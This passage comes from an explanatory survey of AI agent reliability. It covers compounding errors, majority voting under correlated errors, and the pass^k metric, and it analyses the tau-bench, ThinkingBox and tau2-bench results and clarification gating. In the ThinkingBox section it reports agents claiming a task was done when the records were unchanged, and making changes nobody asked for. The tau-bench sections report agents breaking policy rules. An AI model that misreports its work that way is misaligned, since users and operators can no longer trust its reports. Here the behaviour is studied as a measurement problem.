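Linear distortion and exponentially falling success can describe the same agent. Suppose each call independently has a 1% chance of being wrong:

| Calls | Expected number of wrong calls | Chance that none is wrong |
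|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 36.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9% |

The expected number of errors grows linearly with the number of calls, because each call adds its own chance of error. The chance of an error-free chain falls exponentially, because every call has to be right. Which measure matters depends on the task. A market survey with three wrong figures out of 300 may still be useful, but one wrong item number is enough to spoil a product return.

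### Re-grounding

Fan and colleagues recommend re-grounding about every nine steps, which means having the agent read the facts again from an authoritative source. The interval comes from a formula for the number of steps until a response's influence falls below a threshold ε:

H = ⌈ln ε / ln β⌉

With β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, the ratio is 8.4, which rounds up to 9. The β of 0.7 matches the decay they measured, but they had also used that value to generate the questions, so it may not hold for other agents.

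The reasoning behind the interval is also odd. If an error's influence has already faded to 5% after nine steps, rereading the facts then removes very little. For an agent whose errors last longer, with β = 0.9, the formula gives an interval of 29 steps, although such an agent seems to need correction sooner.

Re-grounding can still be worthwhile, but it is better to time it by the task than by a step count. The shop's agent could fetch the order again just before submitting the return and compare the item number with what the shopper asked for. This adds one read-only call right before the only call that changes anything.

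### Replacing agent steps with fixed code

Under the simple model, handing a step to reliable code removes one factor from the product. If an agent has ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time and code takes over five of them without errors, the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises from 90.4% to 95.1%.

In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues tried this at Amazon, where an agent diagnoses warehouse alarms by following a written procedure with 44 decision points, going through 3 to 10 of them for each alarm. The agent used to write new code to query the data at every decision point it reached. Kujanpää and colleagues had a model write a tool for each decision point in advance and repair it against labelled cases. If a tool fails in use, the agent goes back to writing code for that step.

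On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. In production, the tools also cut the median response time by 42%. They eliminated two problems with the old agent, which sometimes queried a similar but wrong measure and sometimes reached the right conclusion but passed it on incorrectly.

Most of the remaining errors in the tools came from four decision points. For three, neither the procedure nor the training cases covered certain unusual values, such as missing data. The fourth had an ambiguous averaging period. In a separate test, adding cases and clarifying the procedure raised the share of generated tools that passed every check from 94.5% to 99.9%.

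Fixed code repeats a mistake every time the same case comes up, but the repetition makes the mistake easier to find in the logs. Like Narasimhan's form, fixed code suits only steps that someone can specify in advance.

### Safe retries

If a call fails 5% of the time for temporary reasons, such as an overloaded server, and the failures are independent, a single retry lowers the failure rate to 0.25%. This works only if the agent can tell that the call failed. The input must also be correct, because resending a wrong input produces the same error.

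Repeating the call also has to be harmless. Reading an order twice changes nothing, but a refund call that times out may have gone through, and a second call could pay the customer twice. Developers can prevent this by making the call idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as making it once. They commonly attach a unique identifier to the request and have the server ignore any later request with the same identifier. The design by Patel and colleagues includes such protocols for tool calls. Without them, the agent should check the record to see whether the first call went through before trying again.

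### Voting

Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent software company Lyzr, propose having several models carry out each step and taking the majority answer. Suppose five voters each have a 5% chance of error, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

P = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116

With five voters, the error rate per step is about 0.12%, lower than that of a single model with a 1% error rate. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 0.6% with one voter to 89% with five.

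Shared errors undo most of this gain. In Patel and colleagues' model, the voters are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. For an individual error rate p, the majority's error rate becomes

ρp + (1 − ρ)P

They report correlations of 0.42 and 0.18 for votes from a single model, depending on how much randomness they allowed in its answers, and about 0.08 for models from different families. Putting those values into the formula gives these results for five voters:

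| Correlation ρ | Error per step | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.12% | 89% |
| 0.08 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.18 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Adding voters can't bring the error rate below ρp. At a correlation of 0.08, that floor is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million steps. Yet Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 voters, and they calculate that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. By their formula, even 13 voters would need a correlation below about 0.00005 to reach 3.4 errors per million.

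*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.42, five votes are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.4.

Models share many errors in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Including weaker models in the vote probably explains part of the shortfall. Limiting the vote to strong models also has a drawback, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

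Choosing voters for their diversity helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. On that benchmark, the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100. This could be useful in an agent, since the harness can stop and ask the user when the vote is split.

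Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with less than half of the votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. For each step, the system drew at least three answers, discarded suspect ones and took a vote. Even an average of one error per million steps would have left only about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. However, each step had a well-defined right move, and the models' occasional mistakes varied enough for the vote to remove them.

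For a call that changes a record, the harness must take the vote before running any of the proposed calls, because making five refund calls would be worse than making one wrong call. The voters also share the trajectory up to that point, a source of correlation that separate exam questions don't have. If an earlier lookup returned the desk lamp's number for the water bottle, five models from five developers would all read the same wrong number and could vote unanimously to return the lamp.

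## Whether an agent succeeds every time

Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 75% on a benchmark. The first always completes the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 75% chance of completing each task on any attempt. An evaluator can detect this difference by running each task several times, but not from the average alone.

| | First agent | Second agent |
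|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| Succeeds in all 8 runs of a task (pass^8) | 75% | 10% |
| Succeeds in at least 1 of 8 runs (pass@8) | 75% | 99.998% |

A shop using the first agent can find out which requests fail and send those to its staff. The second agent may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday. This difference matters only when the same kind of request comes back. If eight customers bring eight different requests, picked at random, either agent has a 10% chance of handling all eight correctly.

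### pass^k and pass@k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If θ is the agent's chance of success on one task, then

pass^k = average of θᵏ over all tasks

This resembles the formula for a chain of calls, but there the exponent counts calls within one run, and here it counts whole runs.

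Since nobody knows θ, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The numerator is the number of ways to pick k runs that all succeeded, and the denominator is the number of ways to pick any k runs. If an agent succeeds in 6 runs out of 8, its estimated pass^2 on that task is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring the observed rate of 6/8 gives 0.56, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. When n equals k, the estimate for a whole benchmark is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

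The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, with the estimate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For 6 successes in 8 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 0.96. This measure suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer-service agent normally gets only one attempt.

An average success rate a puts limits on pass^k:

aᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ a

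The first agent is at the upper limit and the second is at the lower limit. Real agents fall in between, and the only way to find out where is to run them repeatedly.

### tau-bench

Yao and colleagues built tau-bench to test agents in two customer-service settings, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each task has four parts:

- A language model plays the user. It has an instruction that the agent can't see, with the user's identity, wishes and preferences. It reads the agent's messages but not the tool calls.
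- The agent has a written policy, such as a rule that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.
- A database holds the records. The shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, which the agent can read and change only through its tools.
- When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for any facts the user needed.

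In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

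This check can pass a run in which the agent broke a rule, for example by processing the return without asking the user to confirm. The instruction and the starting records stay the same across runs, but the simulated user's wording changes. pass^k on tau-bench therefore reflects both how well an agent handles different conversations about the same request and how much its own output varies.

In 2024 the best agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded 61.2% of the time on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it was much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

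Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop by hand. In just over half, the agent gave a tool a wrong input or gave the user wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it broke the policy, for example by exchanging one item immediately when the customer had two to exchange and the shop allowed only one exchange. In the rest, it left part of the request undone. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate in the shop only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes there relied on common sense. At the airline, where the rules are less intuitive, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

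Average scores have risen a lot since then. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents includes *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where the most consistent agent succeeds 83.1% of the time on a corrected set of airline tasks. Codesota lists an average of 89.7% for the open model GLM-5 on the successor benchmark, tau2-bench. Given only that average, GLM-5's pass^8 could be anywhere from 42% to 90%.

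Smaller models remain far behind. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, ran Qwen3-32B in a ReAct loop on the shop tasks. Its average success rate on a single run was 33.0%, but its pass^4, the share of tasks it completed in all four runs, was 8.2%. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful runs in which a second model, a critic, had checked each action. Compared with ordinary training on successful runs, this lowered the average from 27.6% to 26.1% but raised pass^4 from 12.2% to 16.5%. Keeping the critic on during testing raised the average to 28.3% but cut pass^4 to 9.6%. These differences in pass^4 amount to five to eight tasks, so they are weak evidence for any training method, but the results show that the average and pass^4 can move in opposite directions.

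### Errors in the airline tasks

Errors in tau-bench itself caused some of the failures. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks lists errors such as incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

These errors distort repeated runs in different ways. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing fails every time, so the task looks too hard for it. If the task description is ambiguous, the agent may choose one reasonable reading in some runs and another in others, which makes it look unreliable. The 2024 airline results probably made agents look worse than they were, since no agent could have scored above 52% if all 24 tasks had been impossible to pass.

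Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared agents' results on the full set and on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Their consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain why agents get different results from one run to the next.

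### The Princeton reliability study

That comparison was part of a larger study, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. Each model ran every task five times, and further runs added faults, changed formats or reworded requests. The study has twelve metrics in four dimensions:

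| Dimension | What its metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes vary; agents take similar actions in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased requests | Little trouble with faults and formats; some models are sensitive to paraphrase |
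| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | Confidence matches the success rate better than it used to |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score is

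(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. The first of the two agents with a 75% average has p = 1 on some tasks and p = 0 on the others. Both values give 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second has p = 0.75 on every task, which gives (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so the score should be reported with accuracy. On Princeton HAL's consistency page, an agent with 32.1% accuracy fails predictably enough to score 0.69, slightly more than the 0.65 of an agent with 80.8% accuracy.

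Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. The observed share of successes varies by chance, and squaring turns this variation into extra points. With K runs, the expected score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

so the second agent would score 0.40 on average after five runs, although its true value is 0.25. Correcting for this would lower the leaderboard's top score of 0.77 to about 0.71. The finding that outcome consistency is low across all models is therefore, if anything, understated.

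Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. An operator who uses a higher temperature could see more variation.

The agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but varied the sequence. This is harmless if an agent is looking up two orders, but it matters if the agent sometimes issues a refund before checking the customer's identity. Either way, it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

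To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several dropped noticeably on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the small set of airline tools in tau-bench limits how far a misreading can take the agent off task, while on the open web a misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

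Rabanser and colleagues' agents coped well with faulty tools, while Tian and colleagues' agents did much worse when their tools were faulty, probably because the two studies used different types of fault. Rabanser and colleagues mostly injected timeouts and error responses, which an agent can notice, but some of the faults in the other study produced no sign of an error. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

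As a test of predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after a run. Calibration, the match between confidence and the actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence after every run is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help the operator choose which runs to check. To be useful for that, the ratings also need discrimination, meaning higher confidence after successes than after failures. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench. On GAIA it has stagnated, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

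Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a different weighting could change the trend. The study also used only one harness per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks.

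### Whether capability makes these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that waiting for more capable models is not enough, because high accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can need very different safeguards, as the two agents at 75% do.

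The limits on pass^k show how much is left to measure as accuracy rises:

| Average success rate | Possible pass^8 | Possible pass^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% to 75% | 0% to 75% |
| 99% | 92.3% to 99% | 0.004% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% to 99.9% | 36.8% to 99.9% |

The objection is right that the measures become redundant as accuracy rises, but the accuracy at which this happens depends on how often the agent repeats the task. At 99.9%, an operator who cares about eight runs learns almost nothing more from repeating them. But a company whose agent handles the same request a thousand times a week can still learn little from the average about whether the agent will succeed every time.

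Consistency also isn't always desirable. An agent for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out any metric that conflicts with the agent's purpose.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat average accuracy as a measure of capability and recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in all of k attempts. They add that the evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so if an operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need retesting.

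### ThinkingBox

A larger set of repeated runs supports the Princeton reply. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Like tau-bench, it has a simulated user, written policies and a check on the final records. Every model runs every workflow 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same records.

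Microsoft first published results for 12 models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extended them to 18, including these:

| Model | Average success rate | Passed at least once in 20 runs | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
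| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the two hypothetical agents at 75%. Their averages differ by less than a point, but Astra passed 231 workflows in all 20 runs and failed 147 in all 20, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time. A developer who can check several attempts and keep a good one would get more from Kimi-K3. An operator who needs the same result every time would do better with Astra, after finding out which workflows it can't handle.

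The last column is the share of workflows with 20 successes out of 20, which is also what the estimator C(c, k)/C(n, k) gives here. Li and colleagues mostly report higher figures because they use the shortcut (c/n)ᵏ, which gives some credit for 19 successes out of 20. For GPT-5.4, the shortcut gives 30.6%, compared with 25.2% in Microsoft's post. But the figure Li and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5 is exactly its share of workflows with 20 successes, 241 out of 507. Their headline comparison of Opus 5 with Kimi-K3 therefore seems to mix the two methods, although Opus 5 is far ahead on either.

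Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated user. Li and colleagues had two AI judges check 19,390 of its replies, and the judges flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, so the real rate is probably lower. The share flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, which could affect comparisons between agents.

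### Correct-looking calls and wrong records

ThinkingBox also gives an idea of how many failures an operator would miss without checking the records. In Microsoft's example, a traveller asks for a quiet room and the agent replies that it has added the request. The conversation looks successful, but the special-requests field on the booking is still empty, and the traveller finds out only on arriving at the hotel.

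Microsoft sorted the failed runs by cause. In 12.1% of them, on average across models, a tool successfully changed a record but the change was wrong, for example because the agent picked the wrong booking or value. In 77.5%, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or failed lookup.

The 12.1% understates how often a failed run looks fine. Each run gets only one label, and an unrecovered tool error takes precedence over a wrong change later in the same run. Li and colleagues therefore counted how many failures would have got past simpler checks, using 79,853 failed runs from 12 models:

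| What a simpler check would see | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation normally | 84.9% |
| It also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Two thirds of the failures passed all three checks. Of all failed runs, 99% ended with a wrong database, and 43% included a change that nobody had asked for.

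Of the 121,680 runs in the full set, 41,827 succeeded. Even if every successful run also passed the three checks, failures would make up at least 56% of the runs that looked complete. Several of the 12 models were weak, so the share would be lower for the best ones. Still, a normal ending and an error-free last call are poor evidence that the agent did the work.

For 477 of its 507 workflows, the benchmark checks the records but not the agent's final message, so even 20 successes out of 20 don't show that the user received an accurate report.

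## What the user knows and the agent does not

In tau-bench and ThinkingBox, the agent has to find out during the conversation what the user wants. Real users also know things that no tool can look up, such as their preferences or what is on their phone's screen. An agent can call the right tools correctly and still fail because it guessed wrong about one of these things.

### Two players with separate tools

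The simulated user in tau-bench can provide information but can't do anything else. In technical support, the user often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, therefore gave both sides tools. They model the conversation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each player chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means that neither player sees the whole situation. The model has seven parts:

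(S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, R, U, M), where i is the agent or the user

| Part | Meaning | In phone support |
|---|---|---|
| S | The state of the world and the history so far | The company's customer records, the phone's settings and the conversation |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to player i, either a tool call or a message | The agent can turn on roaming for a line; the user can switch airplane mode on or off |
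| Oᵢ | What player i can observe, either its own tool results or the other player's messages | The agent sees the customer's record; the user sees the phone's status bar |
| T | The rule that turns a state and an action into a new state and an observation | Switching off airplane mode changes the phone and shows the user the new setting |
| R | A score from 0 to 1 for the state | 1 if mobile data works at the end |
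| U | The instructions | The user's scenario and the agent's policy |
| M | All possible messages | Anything that either player might write to the other |

Only one player, the agent or the user, acts per turn. Suppose a user reports that mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account but has no tool for reading the phone, so it asks whether airplane mode is on. The user checks the status bar and tells the agent that it is. The agent asks the user to switch it off, and the user does so with a tool of their own.

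The agent's only information about the phone is what the user wrote. If the user had said, without looking, that airplane mode was off, the agent would have looked for a different fault. The agent and the user still act on one shared world. For example, when the agent turns on roaming in the company's records, the user's phone can connect abroad.

Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, the calls that fix it and a test of the final state. They combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and used a balanced sample of 114. The agent has 13 tools and the simulated user has 30.

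### The cost of working through a user

In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. On telecom, o4-mini scored 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through a user, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks with the agent controlling every tool, including the phone's. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with full control and o4-mini about 67%, so both still failed many tasks, but these scores were 18 and 25 points higher than when the models had to guide a user.

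When the agent had full control of the phone, it also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success. Some of the gap may come from having this information at the start, because an agent talking to a user has to work it out for itself.

Agents guiding a user almost never succeeded when the solution took more than seven actions. Agents with full control also failed many of these long tasks, so their advantage was smaller than on shorter ones.

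### Mistakes by the simulated user

The simulated user also made mistakes. Two reviewers checked each conversation in a set for errors by the simulated user, such as contradicting its instructions. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Setting | Conversations with any user error | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
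| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the user's tools. The simulated user can read the phone's actual state, so it relies less on a long written description.

These errors count against the agent only when there is a user, so they explain part of the 18-point gap for GPT-4.1, though probably a small part. Critical errors affected 6% of telecom conversations, and GPT-4.1 would have failed about half of those tasks anyway, which leaves about 3 points. The 6% is based on 3 conversations out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, but even then the errors would account for only about 8 points.

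The simulated user's mistakes can't explain why GPT-4.1 did so much worse in telecom than in the shop, because that user was more reliable in telecom. They matter more for the shop scores, where critical errors in 12% of conversations mean that even a perfect agent would succeed only about 88% of the time.

### Current scores

The best models now complete nearly all of the telecom tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists 99.1% for both JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, and 98.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash. A model at 99% could gain at most one point from controlling the phone itself, so the gap of about 20 points has closed for these models on these tasks. But the tasks have been public since 2025, and some developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

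Agents score lower in spoken conversations than in text, and they can mishear information that the user did provide. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents on similar customer-service tasks. They succeeded 31% to 51% of the time with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Text models scored about 54% without reasoning and about 85% with it. The voice agents' main problem was confirming the caller's identity. If an agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it couldn't find the account, and the rest of the task failed.

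### When a question is worth asking

An agent that lacks a fact can guess or ask. Asking delays the task and takes up the user's time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, count a needlessly long conversation among the costs of a service agent, along with unnecessary compensation. Guessing costs nothing if the guess is right. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of the question, asking is worthwhile when

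p × L > c

In the water bottle return, the shop allows only one request, so the shopper can't return the desk lamp later. Before submitting the request, the agent could ask whether she wants to return the lamp too. Suppose, using invented figures, that asking costs $0.50, mostly in her time. If the agent doesn't ask and she does want to return the lamp, the shop's staff have to sort it out by hand, which costs $20.

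| Chance that she also wants to return the lamp | Expected cost of not asking | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $0.50 | Go ahead |
| 2.5% | $0.50 | $0.50 | No difference |
| 10% | $2.00 | $0.50 | Ask |

With these figures, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 2.5%. If the shop allowed a second return request, a wrong guess would do much less harm, and the question might not be worth asking.

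The formula holds only if the agent is sure to be right after hearing the answer. If it would still be wrong with probability q, the benefit of asking is only (p − q) × L. The agent should also check whether a tool can supply the fact more easily than the user can. In the original example, the agent found the order number in the shopper's profile, so asking her for it would have wasted her time.

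Estimating p is the hard part. A model that is confident in a wrong guess has no reason to ask the user, however serious the mistake would be.

### An agent that could ask but rarely did

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before Executing*, tested whether agents ask when they should. Their agents used tools for making and editing 3D models, with 500 single-step tasks and 120 that took several steps. Each task came with three flawed requests:

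- An ambiguous request leaves the goal open, such as "Create something" from a user who wants a blue poison-dart frog.
- A request with missing information might ask for a reconstruction from an image without saying where the image is.
- A mistaken request contains an error, such as a flat image file for a tool that needs 3D data.

A simulated user knew the full goal but was instructed to start out vague and give details only when asked.

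The ReAct agent in this study could either write code that called the tools or ask for clarification, but it rarely asked and usually went ahead with the information it had. It succeeded in only 7.8% of the single-step tasks, compared with 12.9% for the same model when it could only write code.

In CLARE, Zhu and colleagues' own system, a separate model call reads the conversation and decides whether the request is complete. If it isn't, the system can't run any tool, and another component turns the reason into a question for the user.

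| Agent | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with the option to ask | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| CLARE without the gate | 27.7% | 13.1% |
| CLARE | 48.6% | 27.2% |
| CLARE with a trained gate | 60.4% | 43.3% |

To train the gate, Zhu and colleagues sampled up to eight different decisions at the same point in a conversation and played each one through to the end with the simulated user. They scored each run as

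V − 0.1 × K

where V, between 0 and 1, is how well the result matched the user's goal and K is the number of turns. An extra question therefore pays off only if it raises the expected match by more than 0.1, which is the rule for asking with L = 1 and c = 0.1. They then trained the gate to prefer the decisions that led to higher scores. On single-step tasks, the trained system took only 0.07 more turns on average than the untrained one, which took 3.65. It therefore seems to have learned mainly to ask better questions, since it hardly asked more of them.

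The evidence for the gate is better than the evidence against ReAct. Removing the gate alone lowered CLARE's score on single-step tasks by 21 points. The ReAct agent differed from CLARE in other ways too. Its prompt told the model to expect a concrete task "already validated by Approver", which probably discouraged it from asking questions, and CLARE's gate had a list of what each kind of task requires. Zhu and colleagues describe CLARE without the gate as equivalent to ReAct, but it scored about 20 points higher than the ReAct agent, so the gate can't account for CLARE's whole lead over ReAct. All the agents and the simulated user ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and stronger models may ask more readily without a gate.

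A gate can also lead the agent to ask too many questions. In 42% of the trained system's failures on ambiguous requests, it got stuck in the conversation and never settled on an action. The system could also choose a poor tool after getting the information it needed. In one case, it learned from its questions that the user wanted a model of Westminster Abbey, then chose a tool designed for single small objects.

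Training on preferences may make an agent less willing to contradict the user. On single-step requests containing a mistake, the version trained by comparing better and worse decisions succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a version trained only to imitate the best runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons favoured agreeable answers, which are wrong when the user has made an error.

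### Users who say less or leave errors standing

Simulated users are usually more helpful than real ones. Barres and colleagues found that agents tended to do better with a user described as comfortable with phones than with one who was anxious about technology and shared information only when asked. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for the kinds of user that each agent handles worst.

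Their method starts with the standard simulated user. A language model reads conversations between that user and the agent, then rewrites the description of the user's behaviour to cause more failures. The method keeps the new description only if the agent does worse and the task stays solvable. AI judges reject it if too many of the failures come from the user inventing facts or abandoning the goal. This check matters because difficult simulated users often spoil the task. Xie and colleagues found critical user errors in 28% of 872 conversations in an earlier benchmark of such users.

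They then tested the final description on 54 telecom tasks that had played no part in the search, running each task three times:

| Agent's model | Success with the standard user | Success with the harder user | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 95.1% | 69.8% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4% | 54.9% | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.7% | 77.7% | 13.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90.1% | 53.1% | 37.0 |
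| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 |
| Muse Glimmer | 80.9% | 49.4% | 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8% | 44.4% | 25.4 |

Even models that had nearly solved the standard tasks did much worse. The drops don't provide a fair ranking of the models, because each model faced a user developed specifically against it. They also don't predict average performance, because the search was designed to find failures. But the failures appear to be genuine. Human reviewers examined 150 of GPT-5.4's failures across five settings. They judged that the user had kept the task valid in 148 and found a specific error by the agent in 143.

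The size of the effect depends heavily on which model plays the user. When GPT-5.4 played the harder user, the GPT-5.4 agent's telecom score fell by 25.3 points. With the same user description, the drop was only 4.3 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the user and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. These models may have followed the description less closely, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure that.

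In the shop and airline settings, the harder users scored 74.3 and 73.1 on an index of similarity to human behaviour, the standard users 72.0 and 67.5, and real people 92.5 and 90.7. The harder users were therefore at least as realistic as the standard ones, but scored about 18 points below real people.

To see what went wrong, Xie and colleagues compared 139 failed runs with runs of the same tasks that succeeded with the standard user. In customer service, the harder users mostly gave little information, revealed their requests gradually, or insisted on one small step at a time. Some also did not notice or did not point out when the agent assumed something false.

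Sparse information and uncorrected assumptions often occurred alongside the agent trusting the user's report without checking it. In phone support, for instance, a user might say that the connection is fine when it is only partly working. The agent could ask for a speed test, but it accepts the report and closes the case. These associations don't prove that the user's behaviour caused a particular error, but the link is plausible because an agent can mistake a user's statement for an observation, just as it can with its own guess.

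Agents also filled gaps with their own assumptions. In a programming task, a user wanted a function that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. The agent asked about units, cut-off values and phrasing all at once, and the user replied only that the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase would do. The agent then invented its own cut-offs. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, its code returned "freezing with a light breeze" when the correct answer was "cold and gentle". The standard user had given the cut-offs when asked, and this harder user would have given them if asked again.

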